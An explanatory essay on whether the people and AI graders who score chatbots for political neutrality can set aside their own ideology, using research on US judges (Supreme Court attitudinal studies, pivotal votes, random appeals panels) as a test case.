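# Can evaluators of AI political neutrality set aside their own ideology?

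## Who evaluates AI political neutrality, and why compare them with judges

A politically neutral AI system does not favour one side of a political dispute. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer political questions for many people, and AI companies, researchers, journalists and governments have begun to score those answers for neutrality. An evaluator is any person or AI system that scores the answers or writes the scoring rules. The scores matter because the answers can persuade people. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), cites research in which AI-generated messages influenced people's attitudes to gun control and climate action.

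In a typical task, the evaluator reads two answers from the same chatbot, one arguing for stricter gun control and the other against it, then decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses this three-way choice and counts only "similarly helpful" as even-handed. For arguments, its criteria are evidence (reputable statistics, concrete examples, expert testimony) and persuasiveness, which includes emotional resonance. Anyone can count the statistics in each answer, but it is a matter of judgement whether a story about a murdered child is as moving as one about a woman who defended herself with a pistol, and people with strong views on guns may well judge it differently.

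### Who does the scoring

Company staff usually decide what to test and how to score it. For the test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company prepared about 500 questions on 100 topics, examples of good answers, and a rubric, meaning written instructions on what to look for and how to score it. An AI grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, then applied the rubric. Anthropic also uses an AI grader in place of human raters. AI firms still pay people to score which responses are better while a model is in training, as Schaul explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

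For Schaul's Washington Post article, itself an evaluation, a reporter read each chatbot's answers and sorted them by hand according to whether they contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Other outside evaluators ask the public to judge. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) asked 10,007 Americans about the partisan slant of anonymised answers, shown in pairs. Academics have also compared chatbots with political parties. For Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, classed each text as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the results with the positions the parties took in that autumn's election.

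Government buyers are the newest evaluators. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director told US federal agencies to write "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies may ask a vendor for the results of its own bias tests. They must also give their staff a way to report answers that break the rule, so any federal employee who uses a chatbot can become an evaluator. The Department of Energy (2026) has since set out the requirement in a letter about its purchasing.

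### Three ways ideology can enter a score

An evaluator may favour a side on purpose. A rater who wants stricter gun laws can see that two answers, one for gun control and one against, are equally good and still mark down the one for control, hoping that the company will strengthen it. The author of a rubric can do the same on a larger scale by listing public-health studies as good evidence and leaving out constitutional argument, knowing which side this helps. Deliberate favouring is dishonest, and ordinary precautions against dishonesty, such as audits, duplicate scoring and dismissal, apply to it.

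Motivated reasoning is harder to catch. It means weighing evidence or arguments to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. It often involves unequal scrutiny, as when an evaluator accepts a welcome statistic at once but asks who collected an unwelcome one, how large the sample was and whether the comparison was fair. These may be good questions, but asking them of only one answer is biased. Psychologists call motivated reasoning identity-protective cognition when it favours conclusions that affirm the standing of one's own cultural or political group. This can happen without a firm view on policy. A hunter with no opinion about background checks may still resist judging one answer better argued than another if it describes gun owners as a danger, because accepting that verdict would reflect badly on friends and family.

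Evaluators who are honest, careful and have no wish to help a side can also score the same answers differently, because they disagree about what neutral treatment is. Suppose research on some narrow question about guns clearly favours one side. One evaluator might think a neutral chatbot should argue both cases equally well, while another thinks it should report the evidence as it stands, even if one answer is weaker as a result.

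Published definitions of neutrality differ in much the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) checks whether answers to opposing requests have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side, and the same share of each side, should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective. The federal definition in Vought's memo forbids manipulating responses "in favor of ideological dogmas", and the memo separately requires truth-seeking. An accurate answer on gun control that most gun owners found unfair could meet the truth-seeking requirement but fail Stray's test.

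Some disputes concern which questions have two sides. One of Schaul's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Google's Gemini gave arguments for both sides, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. An evaluator could call Gemini's answer the only balanced one, or say a case for conquest has no place in a neutral answer. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, wants OpenAI to broaden its definition of political bias. Its researchers had asked for a one-word answer on which party was more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown.

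Self-control means holding to a standard despite one's wishes, so evaluators who sincerely hold different standards can disagree without any failure of self-control. Oaths, warnings and training in impartiality would not resolve this kind of disagreement. People can resolve it only by agreeing on a definition, but if they don't agree, they can still state which definition a score uses.

Sincere disagreement can be hard to distinguish from motivated reasoning, since a definition may seem natural to someone partly because it helps their side. A partial check is to swap the positions that the two gun control answers defend while keeping each answer's length, sourcing and tone the same. An evaluator with a consistent standard will still prefer the better-sourced answer. If the evaluator instead switches answers to stay with the same position, ideology has affected the score, though the swap doesn't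 show whether the evaluator was aware of it.

### No neutral point, but degrees of neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no definition could end the dispute. They take neutrality to mean impartiality between political viewpoints, and give several reasons why nobody can fully achieve it. The ideal rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some viewpoints reject. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. Taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it. They also identify technical obstacles. People with views of their own supply the training data and feedback, and a model's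 output varies from one run to the next, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways developers can still approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the AI systems in use. Here is what each could mean for a question about gun control.

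| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model describes current law and does not take up the question | Users may be confused, or read a bare fact as an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones can look as credible as strong ones |
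| Answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The label does not remove the influence |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Users in Texas and California get the same answer | Nobody gets an answer fitted to their needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know of a slant can still be swayed by it |
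| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Answers conflict, and unsafe models may spread |

These approximations conflict because a model that mirrors each user cannot give all users the same answer. An evaluator who rewards uniform neutrality will therefore penalise reflective neutrality, so someone has to choose between them before scoring starts.

The argument is strongest against the idea of neutrality as a point between left and right, and weaker against narrower tests of equal treatment. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other has treated them unequally, wherever the political centre lies. Fisher and colleagues partly allow for this, accepting that certain forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance.

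In their own trial of the framework, the choices began early. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a neutral model should answer them directly, without balancing viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, and they describe it as overly cautious. An evaluator who considers some of those rights politically contested might have rated it higher.

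### Why judges are a useful test

Whether people can keep their ideology out of a judgement is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it longest in judges. A federal judge in the United States swears to do justice "without respect to persons" and perform the duties of the office impartially. Judges must by law step aside from a case if someone might reasonably question their impartiality. Almost all have spent years in legal practice, where lawyers learn to argue for whichever side hires them. They hold office for life, so no employer can punish them for an unwelcome decision. In major cases they publish their reasons, which other judges and lawyers can criticise, and their votes go on the public record under their names. A paid rater of chatbot answers typically has none of these safeguards, and the company that collects the scores usually keeps them private.

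Judges are a demanding test of the idea that professional discipline can overcome politics. If they can set their politics aside, features of their job may be worth copying. If they cannot, a short training course for raters is unlikely to do better, although judging a lawsuit and scoring a chatbot differ in ways that limit the comparison. Opinion on judges is divided. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2019) write in *Politics and the Legal System* that one traditional account treats judges as "value-free umpires" who settle disputes by the law alone, but that most social scientists reject any explanation of judging that leaves out the judge's policy preferences.

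### The federal courts and the appointing president

Federal cases begin in one of 94 trial courts, called district courts, where a single judge usually presides and either the judge or a jury decides the facts. The losing side can generally appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals. A three-judge panel then reviews the case for legal error, without hearing witnesses again, and decides by majority. One judge writes an opinion for the majority, and a judge who disagrees can write a dissent. The courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, which makes the panels valuable to researchers.

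The Supreme Court has nine justices, who normally hear cases together. They choose nearly all of their cases and in recent years have heard about sixty of the several thousand they are asked to hear each year. When the outcome of a dispute is clear, parties tend to settle or not appeal, so courts see a disproportionate share of hard cases, and that share grows at each level. This filtering, called case selection, makes judges look more divided than they would if they decided all legal disputes.

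The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them. Researchers commonly use the nominating president's party as a stand-in for a judge's ideology, and speak of Republican and Democratic appointees. This measure requires no judgement calls, so every researcher will classify a judge the same way. It also avoids the circular reasoning of calling a judge conservative because of conservative votes and then using that label to explain the same votes.

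Epstein and colleagues describe several weaknesses of this proxy. Presidents of the same party differ in ideology. On one measure of economic liberalism, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was closer to the Republican Richard Nixon than to his fellow Democrat Lyndon Johnson. Presidents also choose judges for reasons other than ideology. Ronald Reagan chose Sandra Day O'Connor largely to appeal to women voters, and Dwight Eisenhower chose Earl Warren in return for help in his campaign. Judges can also change after they are appointed. Harry Blackmun, whom Nixon appointed in 1970, began as one of the Supreme Court's most conservative justices and became one of its most consistent liberals. In the lower courts, a judge may reflect a senator's views more than the president's, because a custom called senatorial courtesy gives considerable influence to a senator of the president's party from the state with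 the vacancy.

Most of these errors make the two groups look more alike. A Republican appointee with liberal views, for example, pulls the Republican average towards the Democratic one. The proxy therefore tends to understate the influence of ideology, and a small difference between the parties does not prove that ideology has no influence. The proxy could also overstate that influence if the two parties' appointees differ in age or career, because those differences may explain some of the gap.

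### What would count as evidence

The basic measure is the party effect, the difference between the votes of Republican and Democratic appointees in comparable cases. If professionals set their ideology aside, this effect should be close to zero even in politically charged cases where the law leaves room for choice. Judges' votes also shouldn't depend on which political side stands to gain, or on which colleagues sit with them, unless a colleague offers a better legal argument. Agreement in easy cases is weak evidence that judges set ideology aside, because clear law can lead them to the same result whatever their preferences.

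A large party effect in comparable cases would count against the claim, especially if it grew where the political stakes were high and the law was unclear, but it would not show how ideology influenced the decisions. Judges may disagree, for example, about whether a gun law violates the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. A judge who asks what the amendment meant when it was adopted may strike the law down, while one who gives weight to public safety may uphold it. Presidents choose judges partly for such legal philosophies, so a party effect can come from sincere disagreement about the law as well as from motivated reasoning or deliberate favouritism. Experiments can help separate these explanations by holding the law and the facts fixed and changing only which side benefits. If a judge's answer then changes, legal philosophy is a poor explanation.

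## Supreme Court votes and the attitudinal model

American legal scholars of the early twentieth century mostly described judging as finding the right rule and applying it, with no place for the judge's own preferences. By the 1920s some of them doubted this, and in 1948 the political scientist C. Herman Pritchett pursued that doubt in *The Roosevelt Court*. *The Intersection of Judicial Attitudes and Litigant Selection Theories* (Yates and Coggins, 2009) describes the book as among the first to study court decisions systematically, and recounts that Pritchett asked why judges disagreed so often if they were merely declaring the law. The justices all read the same statutes, precedents and briefs, so when two of them vote differently in the same case, the reason must be some difference between them.

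Later researchers tried to describe that difference more precisely. In the 1960s Glendon Schubert gave each justice an "ideal point", a position on a scale from liberal to conservative. In 1976 David Rohde and Harold Spaeth defined the attitudes behind such positions as lasting beliefs about the parties to a case (such as a trade union or a criminal defendant) and about the situation in which the parties meet. Jeffrey Segal and Spaeth gave the attitudinal model its standard form in a 1993 book and answered their critics in a second book in 2002.

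### What the model claims

Segal and Spaeth hold that justices decide on "the facts of the case juxtaposed against their personal policy preferences". Police searches, for example, can be ranked by how intrusive they are, from a look through a car window to a night-time raid on a home without a warrant. The facts of a case determine where its search falls on this scale. Each justice has a point beyond which a search is unacceptable, and a conservative's point is further along the scale than a liberal's. A justice votes for the police if the search falls short of that point and for the defendant if it falls beyond it, so two justices disagree only about searches that fall between their points. Written opinions cite many precedents and statutes, but Segal and Spaeth see no systematic evidence that these influence the votes.

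Lee Epstein's introduction to a 2003 symposium on the model, published in the newsletter *Law and Courts*, lists three conditions for it to apply. The judges must not answer to voters or politicians, must have no ambition for higher office, and must sit on a court of last resort that chooses its own cases. Only the Supreme Court meets all three. Its justices serve for life and have almost no higher office to seek. No court can reverse them, whereas an appeals judge who ignores precedent risks reversal. Because they choose their cases, they can skip disputes that the law plainly settles and hear those that leave them a choice. The model covers only the vote on who wins, and Segal and Spaeth accept that it does not fully apply to lower courts.

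These conditions remove most of the outside pressure on a justice to be impartial. Justices still have their own commitment to impartiality, an oath, and a duty to publish their reasons, so the Court is a good place to study how well self-restraint works with little enforcement.

### Scoring justices before they vote

Much early work on the Court was circular, because it inferred the justices' attitudes from their votes and then used those attitudes to explain the same votes. Yates and Coggins give the analogy of a member of Congress who votes for liberal bills. The member may hold liberal views or may only be pleasing liberal constituents, and the voting record doesn't show which.

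Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, looked for evidence that came before a justice's first vote on the Court. They collected editorials about each nominee from two liberal newspapers, the New York Times and the Washington Post, and two conservative ones, the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times. They kept only those that appeared between the president's nomination and the Senate's confirmation vote. Coders then labelled each paragraph liberal, moderate, conservative or not applicable. Support for the rights of criminal defendants counted as liberal, for instance, and a paragraph that credited the nominee with both liberal and conservative values counted as moderate. If L, M and C are the numbers of liberal, moderate and conservative paragraphs, the score is:

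(L − C) / (L + M + C)

The scale runs from −1 (unanimously conservative) to +1 (unanimously liberal). A nominee with 12 liberal, 5 moderate and 3 conservative paragraphs would score (12 − 3)/20, or 0.45.

Segal and Cover compared these scores with the share of each justice's civil liberties votes that went in a liberal direction between 1953 and the late 1980s. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Squared, that means the scores account for about 64% of the variation between the justices' records. This is a strong result for scores based on a few newspaper paragraphs, some written decades before the last of the votes. But the comparison uses one career average per justice and fewer than twenty justices, so it doesn't show that the scores predict 64% of individual votes.

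The political scientist Howard Gillman objected in the 2003 symposium that Segal and Spaeth had tested the model almost entirely on civil liberties cases, where ideology should matter most. Segal and Spaeth replied by rerunning the comparison on nearly all the Court's decisions since 1953, and the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757. Segal later argued in *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* that the link also holds on the Court under John Roberts, chief justice since 2005.

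The scores do not separate a nominee's political views from their legal ones, and studying more cases would not fix this. They measure the reputation that editorial writers give a nominee based on public information, which includes earlier rulings if the nominee is already a judge. A nominee known for reading defendants' rights narrowly might do so because they want criminals punished or because of a theory of how to read the Constitution, and the coders would label an editorial's paragraph about this as conservative either way. The scores are still independent of the later votes, as the method requires.

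### A weaker fit for the older justices

*Ideological Values and the Votes of Justices Revisited* (Segal, Epstein and colleagues, 1994) extended the scores back to eleven justices appointed by Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman, and forward to two appointed by George H. W. Bush. For the appointees of Eisenhower through Bush, the correlation was again 0.80 for civil liberties votes, and it was 0.62 for economic cases such as union disputes and business regulation. For the Roosevelt and Truman appointees, it was only 0.46 for civil liberties and 0.39 for economic cases. With eleven justices, correlations of that size turn up by chance fairly often. Here are seven of the justices from the paper's data.

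| Justice | Appointed by | Editorial score | Liberal civil liberties votes | Liberal economic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Douglas | Roosevelt | 0.46 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Robert Jackson | Roosevelt | 1.00 | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Earl Warren | Eisenhower | 0.50 | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Thurgood Marshall | Johnson | 1.00 | 81.4% | 65.9% |
| Harry Blackmun | Nixon | −0.77 | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| Antonin Scalia | Reagan | −1.00 | 29.7% | 44.1% |
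| David Souter | Bush | −0.34 | 41.7% | 47.4% |

Douglas and Jackson account for much of the weakness in the correlation between justices' ideology scores and their civil liberties votes. Jackson's perfect liberal score came largely from two editorial remarks about his loyalty to the New Deal, Roosevelt's economic programme. Douglas had run the federal agency that regulates the stock market so fairly that even the Wall Street Journal described him in moderate terms, but he became one of the most liberal justices of his generation. Leaving both out raises the correlation to 0.72, though almost any theory fits better when the cases it explains worst are removed.

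Segal and colleagues suspect that the measure is at fault. Earlier nominees drew fewer than one editorial per newspaper on average, compared with more than two for later nominees, and editors in the 1930s and 1940s wrote far more about economics than about civil liberties. But scores based on remarks about economics should have predicted economic votes well, and that correlation is the lowest of all. Segal and colleagues also allow that other factors may have influenced votes alongside ideology in those years, when the Court's mix of cases was changing and the justices had only recently stopped routinely agreeing in public.

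The scores did better in a forecast. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg had just joined the Court, Segal and colleagues used her score of 0.36 to predict that about 60% of her civil liberties votes would be liberal. In Segal and Spaeth's later data, 64.4% were liberal.

### Coding votes as liberal or conservative

The vote shares in these comparisons also come from evaluators. Most researchers take them from the Supreme Court Database, which Spaeth compiled. Its rubric classifies votes as liberal or conservative according to the issue, the kind of parties and who won. A vote for the government counts as liberal in a dispute with an employer over job discrimination, but as conservative when a suspect challenges a police search.

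Gillman points out that Spaeth had made the model his life's work and coded the votes after seeing them. Asked how he chose between coding by the litigant and coding by the legal issue, Spaeth said he had no rule and decided ad hoc. The choice matters in *Bush v. Gore*, the decision that stopped the Florida recount and settled the 2000 presidential election for George W. Bush. The majority relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in a way Gillman calls incredibly liberal, but the database lists the decision as conservative because Bush won. Coding it as liberal would have lowered the correlation. Segal and Spaeth answered that checks on the coding had found two errors for one period of the Court (98.6% reliability) and one for another (99.5%), and that anyone who dislikes a code can change it.

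A high reliability figure shows that people apply the rules consistently, whether or not the rules are right. There is some independent evidence on whether they are right. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, reviewed 110 randomly chosen cases himself, and his coding matched the database in 75% of them, according to *Politics from the Bench?* (Clark, Montagnes and Spenkuch, 2022). Clark and colleagues reran their own study of ideology and votes with a revised set of codes and got virtually the same results, so the ideological pattern does not depend on the disputed cases. Still, disagreement in one case out of four is a lot for a detailed rubric, and it is usually easier to see who won a lawsuit than which side a chatbot's answer favours.

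### Hard cases and unanimous decisions

Case selection limits how far these findings extend. According to Yates and Coggins, the federal appeals courts disposed of about 7,500 criminal cases a year between 1997 and 2004. The Supreme Court was asked to review about 2,100 of them a year and accepted about 28. Ideological division in the accepted cases is weak evidence about the thousands that ended earlier.

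Attitudinalists accept this, since the justices' freedom to choose cases is one of the conditions of the model. Segal and Spaeth compare the criticism to faulting a theory of presidents for failing to explain governors. Their reply defends the model by limiting it to the claim that ideology explains votes in disputes the law has not settled. Similarly, people scoring chatbots may divide by party over a few hard questions and agree about nearly everything else, so the size of the division depends on which questions are in the test.

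The selection of cases could also hide the effect of ideology on a court's decisions. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that if both sides know how a court leans, they will settle the disputes that its leaning would decide. The remaining disputes could go either way, so each side should win about half of them. Yates and Coggins looked for this pattern in the Supreme Court's criminal procedure decisions from 1953 to 2004. The ideology of the Court's middle justice had no detectable effect on the share of liberal decisions in terms when that share was close to half, but it had a larger effect as the share moved away from half.

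Yates and Coggins took this as a sign that effective sorting cancels ideology, but arithmetic nearly guarantees the result, because when exactly half the decisions are liberal, ideology has no departure from half to explain. They acknowledge that they built their measure of sorting partly from the outcome they wanted to explain, and defend it as the best available.

Unanimous decisions are a more serious difficulty for the view that policy preferences drive votes. The nine justices agreed in about 38% of the cases since the Second World War that Clark and colleagues analysed, even though the Court chose these cases, often because lower courts had disagreed, and its members at the time included some of the most liberal and most conservative judges in the country.

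Segal and Spaeth answer that a unanimous case lies to one side of every justice's point on the line. For example, all nine would object to a sufficiently outrageous search. This explanation is plausible for cases the Court takes to correct an extreme ruling. Herbert Kritzer, another contributor to the symposium, had looked at unanimous cases and found it very hard to accept. Segal and Spaeth replied that he had not shown what else influenced the votes.

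Their answer, that a unanimous case lies to one side of every justice, is also circular unless researchers measure the case's position without looking at the votes. Otherwise it only restates that the justices agreed. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) conclude that unanimity is inconsistent with an extreme version of the view that justices merely vote their politics. They attribute unanimity to a real commitment to legal reasoning, the low ideological stakes of many cases, and a mild dislike of the work of dissenting. Only the first is a form of impartiality. A justice who goes along with colleagues to save effort has not set politics aside, and evaluators of chatbots may likewise agree for reasons other than impartiality. Epstein, Landes and Posner also found that appeals court judges' votes respond to who else is on the panel, which a model built on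 individual preferences does not predict.

### When one vote decides the case

Even if the ideological gap in non-unanimous cases is real, it could come from legal philosophy alone, with each justice sincerely applying a different theory of the law. Clark and colleagues tested this with about 76,000 votes from the end of the Second World War onwards. They asked whether a justice's ideology matters more when the vote is pivotal, meaning that switching it would change who wins.

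A justice's vote decides the case if the other eight are split four to four, but not if they are split five to three. Justices usually know which situation they are in, because they circulate draft opinions and can change their votes until the Court announces the decision. At least one justice changes their vote in nearly one case in five.

Legal philosophy gives a justice no reason to vote differently depending on how the other eight are split. A justice who believes that a gun law violates the Second Amendment should say so whether or not the others are evenly divided. If conservatives vote more conservatively and liberals more liberally when their vote would decide the case, in cases that are otherwise alike, they appear to be taking the result into account.

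Before any adjustment, moving from the most liberal editorial score to the most conservative raises the chance of a conservative vote by about 30 percentage points when the vote is not pivotal and by about 58 points when it is. Much of that difference arises because votes are pivotal only in close cases, which tend to be the most divisive. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each justice's pivotal and non-pivotal votes within close cases, controlling for the area of law and changes in the Court's membership. The increase was still 6.4 points larger for pivotal votes, with a standard error of 3.1.

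They ran two checks. They randomly shuffled which justices in each case counted as pivotal, repeating this 10,000 times, and the real estimate was larger than random shuffling would be likely to produce. They also pretended that the Court needed a two-thirds majority to overturn a ruling, and found no extra gap at that imaginary threshold.

A ruling sets a clear precedent only if a majority of justices signs one opinion. A justice can agree about who should win but write separately to reject the reasoning, which sometimes leaves the Court without a majority opinion. A single vote can therefore decide the precedent, the result, or both. Clark and colleagues separated the two to see which the justices were after. The extra ideological gap was about 9 points when the precedent depended on the justice's vote and roughly zero when only the result did. Justices were also less likely to write separately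 when doing so would have left the Court without a clear precedent.

Clark and colleagues conclude that justices weigh deciding a case correctly, under the law as they see it, against moving the law towards their own views. So a litigant can lose even when the deciding justice believes existing law entitles them to win. Posner has offered a more innocent explanation, that close cases are legally uncertain and justices fall back on ideology to decide them. If so, the extra gap should be larger where the law is less clear. But it was about the same whether or not the lower-court judges had split over the case, and it was no larger where different courts had issued conflicting rulings.

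The evidence for strategic voting is real but modest. The fully controlled estimate is only about twice its standard error, and it is small compared with the 30-point gap that appears even when the justice's vote changes nothing. Strategy therefore does not explain most of the ideological pattern. A wider gap when the vote matters also does not prove that a justice knowingly bends the law. Motivated reasoning should grow with the stakes too, because a justice whose vote will set a precedent has more reason to be convinced by arguments for the outcome they prefer.

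### Values that the law calls for

*How Much Judicial Politicization is There?*, an essay in the online magazine Law & Liberty, explains how a strong correlation could arise even if judges have no political motive. Nearly every mainstream ideology has a coherent legal theory that tends to produce results the ideology's supporters like. Presidents who choose judges for their legal philosophies can therefore get the votes they want from judges who apply the law honestly. The essay adds that many judges probably adopted their theory because it fitted their values.

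Gillman goes further and argues that ideology is sometimes internal to law. The Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches and "cruel and unusual" punishments. No judge can decide whether a search was unreasonable without weighing privacy against public safety, and liberals and conservatives weigh these differently. A judge who weighs them is following the text's instruction. Ruling for a defendant because he belongs to the judge's party would be foreign to the law, as would announcing a rule the judge does not believe in to help a favoured side win. Gillman's test is good faith, meaning that law influences a decision when the judge acts on a sincere understanding of it.

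Gillman thinks the majority in *Bush v. Gore* failed that test, and Segal and Spaeth agree. But Segal and Spaeth treat the case as typical of the Court, while Gillman considers it a scandal because he thinks justices normally believe what they write.

Segal and Spaeth reply that good faith explains nothing. People are good at persuading themselves, and if all we can say is that judges have convinced themselves they are following the law, the theory makes no falsifiable prediction. They describe themselves as agnostic about whether justices reason in this motivated way, since they see no way to test it. Gillman welcomes the agnosticism but argues that researchers who take no position on what justices believe cannot also claim to have shown that justices don't take the law seriously. He is right, and this rules out the strongest reading of the model, which *Attitudes About Attitudes*, a review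 of the 2002 book, describes as the view that justices lack "any genuine fidelity to law".

Segal and Spaeth propose testing whether law constrains votes by checking whether a justice who opposed a legal rule before the Court adopted it follows it afterwards. If the justice does, the law has moved a vote against the justice's preference. Kritzer and Mark Richards had reported similar-looking evidence. After the Court relaxed its standard for sufficient grounds for a police search in 1983, the justices gave weight to lower courts' findings on that point, which had made no measurable difference before. The change also appeared among justices who served both before and after 1983. Segal and Spaeth answered that a conservative Court had adopted the new standard and then kept deciding conservatively, and that in a period of steady drift nearly any dividing date would show a difference. Kritzer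 and Richards's evidence cannot settle the matter because they did not separate the justices who had opposed the change from those who wanted it.

Justices sometimes vote against their apparent politics. In Segal and Spaeth's data, the conservative Clarence Thomas voted to strike down 40% of the conservative laws, and the liberal William Brennan voted to strike down 4 of 11 liberal ones. Between 1986 and 1991, Marshall, also a liberal, joined nine separate opinions by the conservative Scalia. These choices may reflect legal conviction, or a single left-right scale may describe justices poorly. Segal and Spaeth say they never expected a justice to hold the same position on that scale for every issue.

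### What a voting record leaves open

The voting record is enough to reject the idea that the justices' politics have no bearing on their decisions in contested cases, but it does not measure how hard anyone tried to be impartial. Three conservative justices could have identical records if one favoured her side on purpose, another fell into motivated reasoning and a third sincerely applied a conservative legal philosophy, although only the second would have tried to be impartial and failed.

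Asking them would not help much, because all three would probably say that they follow the law, and the second would believe it and be wrong. There is also no comparison group of justices freed from the duty of impartiality that would show how much wider the ideological gap is when justices do not try to close it. The Court never hears two cases that differ only in which side benefits, but an experimenter can write them, and can also avoid case selection by giving every judge the same case.

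## Random panels on the federal appeals courts

The federal appeals courts come close to such an experiment, though nobody designed one. Each court assigns judges to panels more or less at random, so some appeals go to three Republican appointees and others to three Democratic appointees. The two groups of appeals are similar on average, so if all-Republican panels rule for employers more often, it isn't because those employers had better cases. Drug trials use the same logic when they randomly choose which patients get the drug.

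Supreme Court votes cannot support this kind of claim, because the same nine justices hear nearly every case and nobody can see how other justices would have ruled.

The lottery shows how much the appointing party of a panel's members matters, but not why it matters.

### How random the assignment is

A chief judge, clerk or court executive builds the calendar of panels, often six months or a year ahead, and does not simply draw judges at random. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Chilton and Levy (2015) tested whether the resulting panels look random, using 10,364 panels that sat in twelve appeals courts between September 2008 and August 2013. For each court and year, they simulated the same number of panels 100,000 times, choosing judges at random but picking each one about as often as that judge had really sat. They then compared the number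 of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels. Several courts departed from the random pattern, and Chilton and Levy are about 97% confident that chance alone does not explain the departures.

They do not suspect anyone of stacking panels. Officials space out each judge's sittings, work around holidays, accommodate semi-retired "senior" judges and replace judges who step aside from a case. Innocent rules can still change the political balance of panels. If a court's senior judges were mostly Republican appointees, for example, a rule against seating two of them together would reduce the number of all-Republican panels.

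A shortage of all-Republican panels would not bias the comparison as long as those panels received the same mix of cases as the others. Chilton and Levy treat the assignment of cases to panels as a separate question and do not test it. Cohen and Dehejia (2025) tested it in *Judges Judging Judges*, using about 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020. Panels with more and fewer Democratic appointees received similar shares of civil and criminal cases, and the trial judges whose rulings they reviewed were similar in party, age, gender and race. This test can't cover anything missing from the records, such as the strength of each appeal, but it makes a serious bias less likely.

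A larger problem can arise after assignment, because panels decide which of their opinions to publish, and only published opinions bind later panels. Cohen and Dehejia found that panels with more Democratic appointees publish more often. Researchers who study only published decisions are therefore comparing sets of cases that the judges helped to select, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Much of the research has this weakness, including the best-known study.

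### Votes in contested areas of law

For that study, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, gathered 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 votes, from 1970 to 2002. They chose areas of law where they expected judges to divide by ideology: abortion, affirmative action, campaign finance, capital punishment, criminal appeals, environmental regulation, and discrimination by race, sex or disability. They added four more technical areas:

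- takings, where owners say the government took their property without fair payment;
- challenges to federal laws under the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states;
- claims under the Contracts Clause, which limits the states' power to interfere with contracts;
- attempts to "pierce the corporate veil", which means making a company's owners pay its debts.

A vote counted as liberal if, for instance, it gave a discrimination plaintiff any relief or upheld an environmental rule against an industry challenge.

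Sunstein and colleagues tested three hypotheses. Ideological voting means that the appointing president's party predicts a judge's vote. Ideological dampening means that judges vote less in line with that party when the other two judges on the panel are appointees of the other party. Ideological amplification means that they vote more in line with it when the other two are appointees of the same party. Dampening and amplification are panel effects, which are changes in a judge's vote that come from who else is on the panel.

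Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%, a party effect of 13 percentage points. These averages give every area of law equal weight, so 55 campaign finance decisions count as much as 1,176 criminal ones. Weighting each area by its number of decisions would reduce the gap to about 11 points. Either way, the two groups overlap a great deal. About half of the votes by Democratic appointees were conservative, and more than a third of those by Republican appointees were liberal.

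Colleagues influenced judges' votes about as much as party did. Here are the shares of liberal votes in the ten areas where Republican and Democratic appointees differed.

| Judge | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees votes almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. In affirmative action cases, lone Republican appointees supported the programmes slightly more often than lone Democratic appointees did, at 65% compared with 61%.

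The panel's ruling matters more to the people in a lawsuit than any single vote. Across all thirteen areas, panels of three Democratic appointees issued liberal rulings 61% of the time. The figure was 50% with two Democratic appointees, 39% with one and 34% with none.

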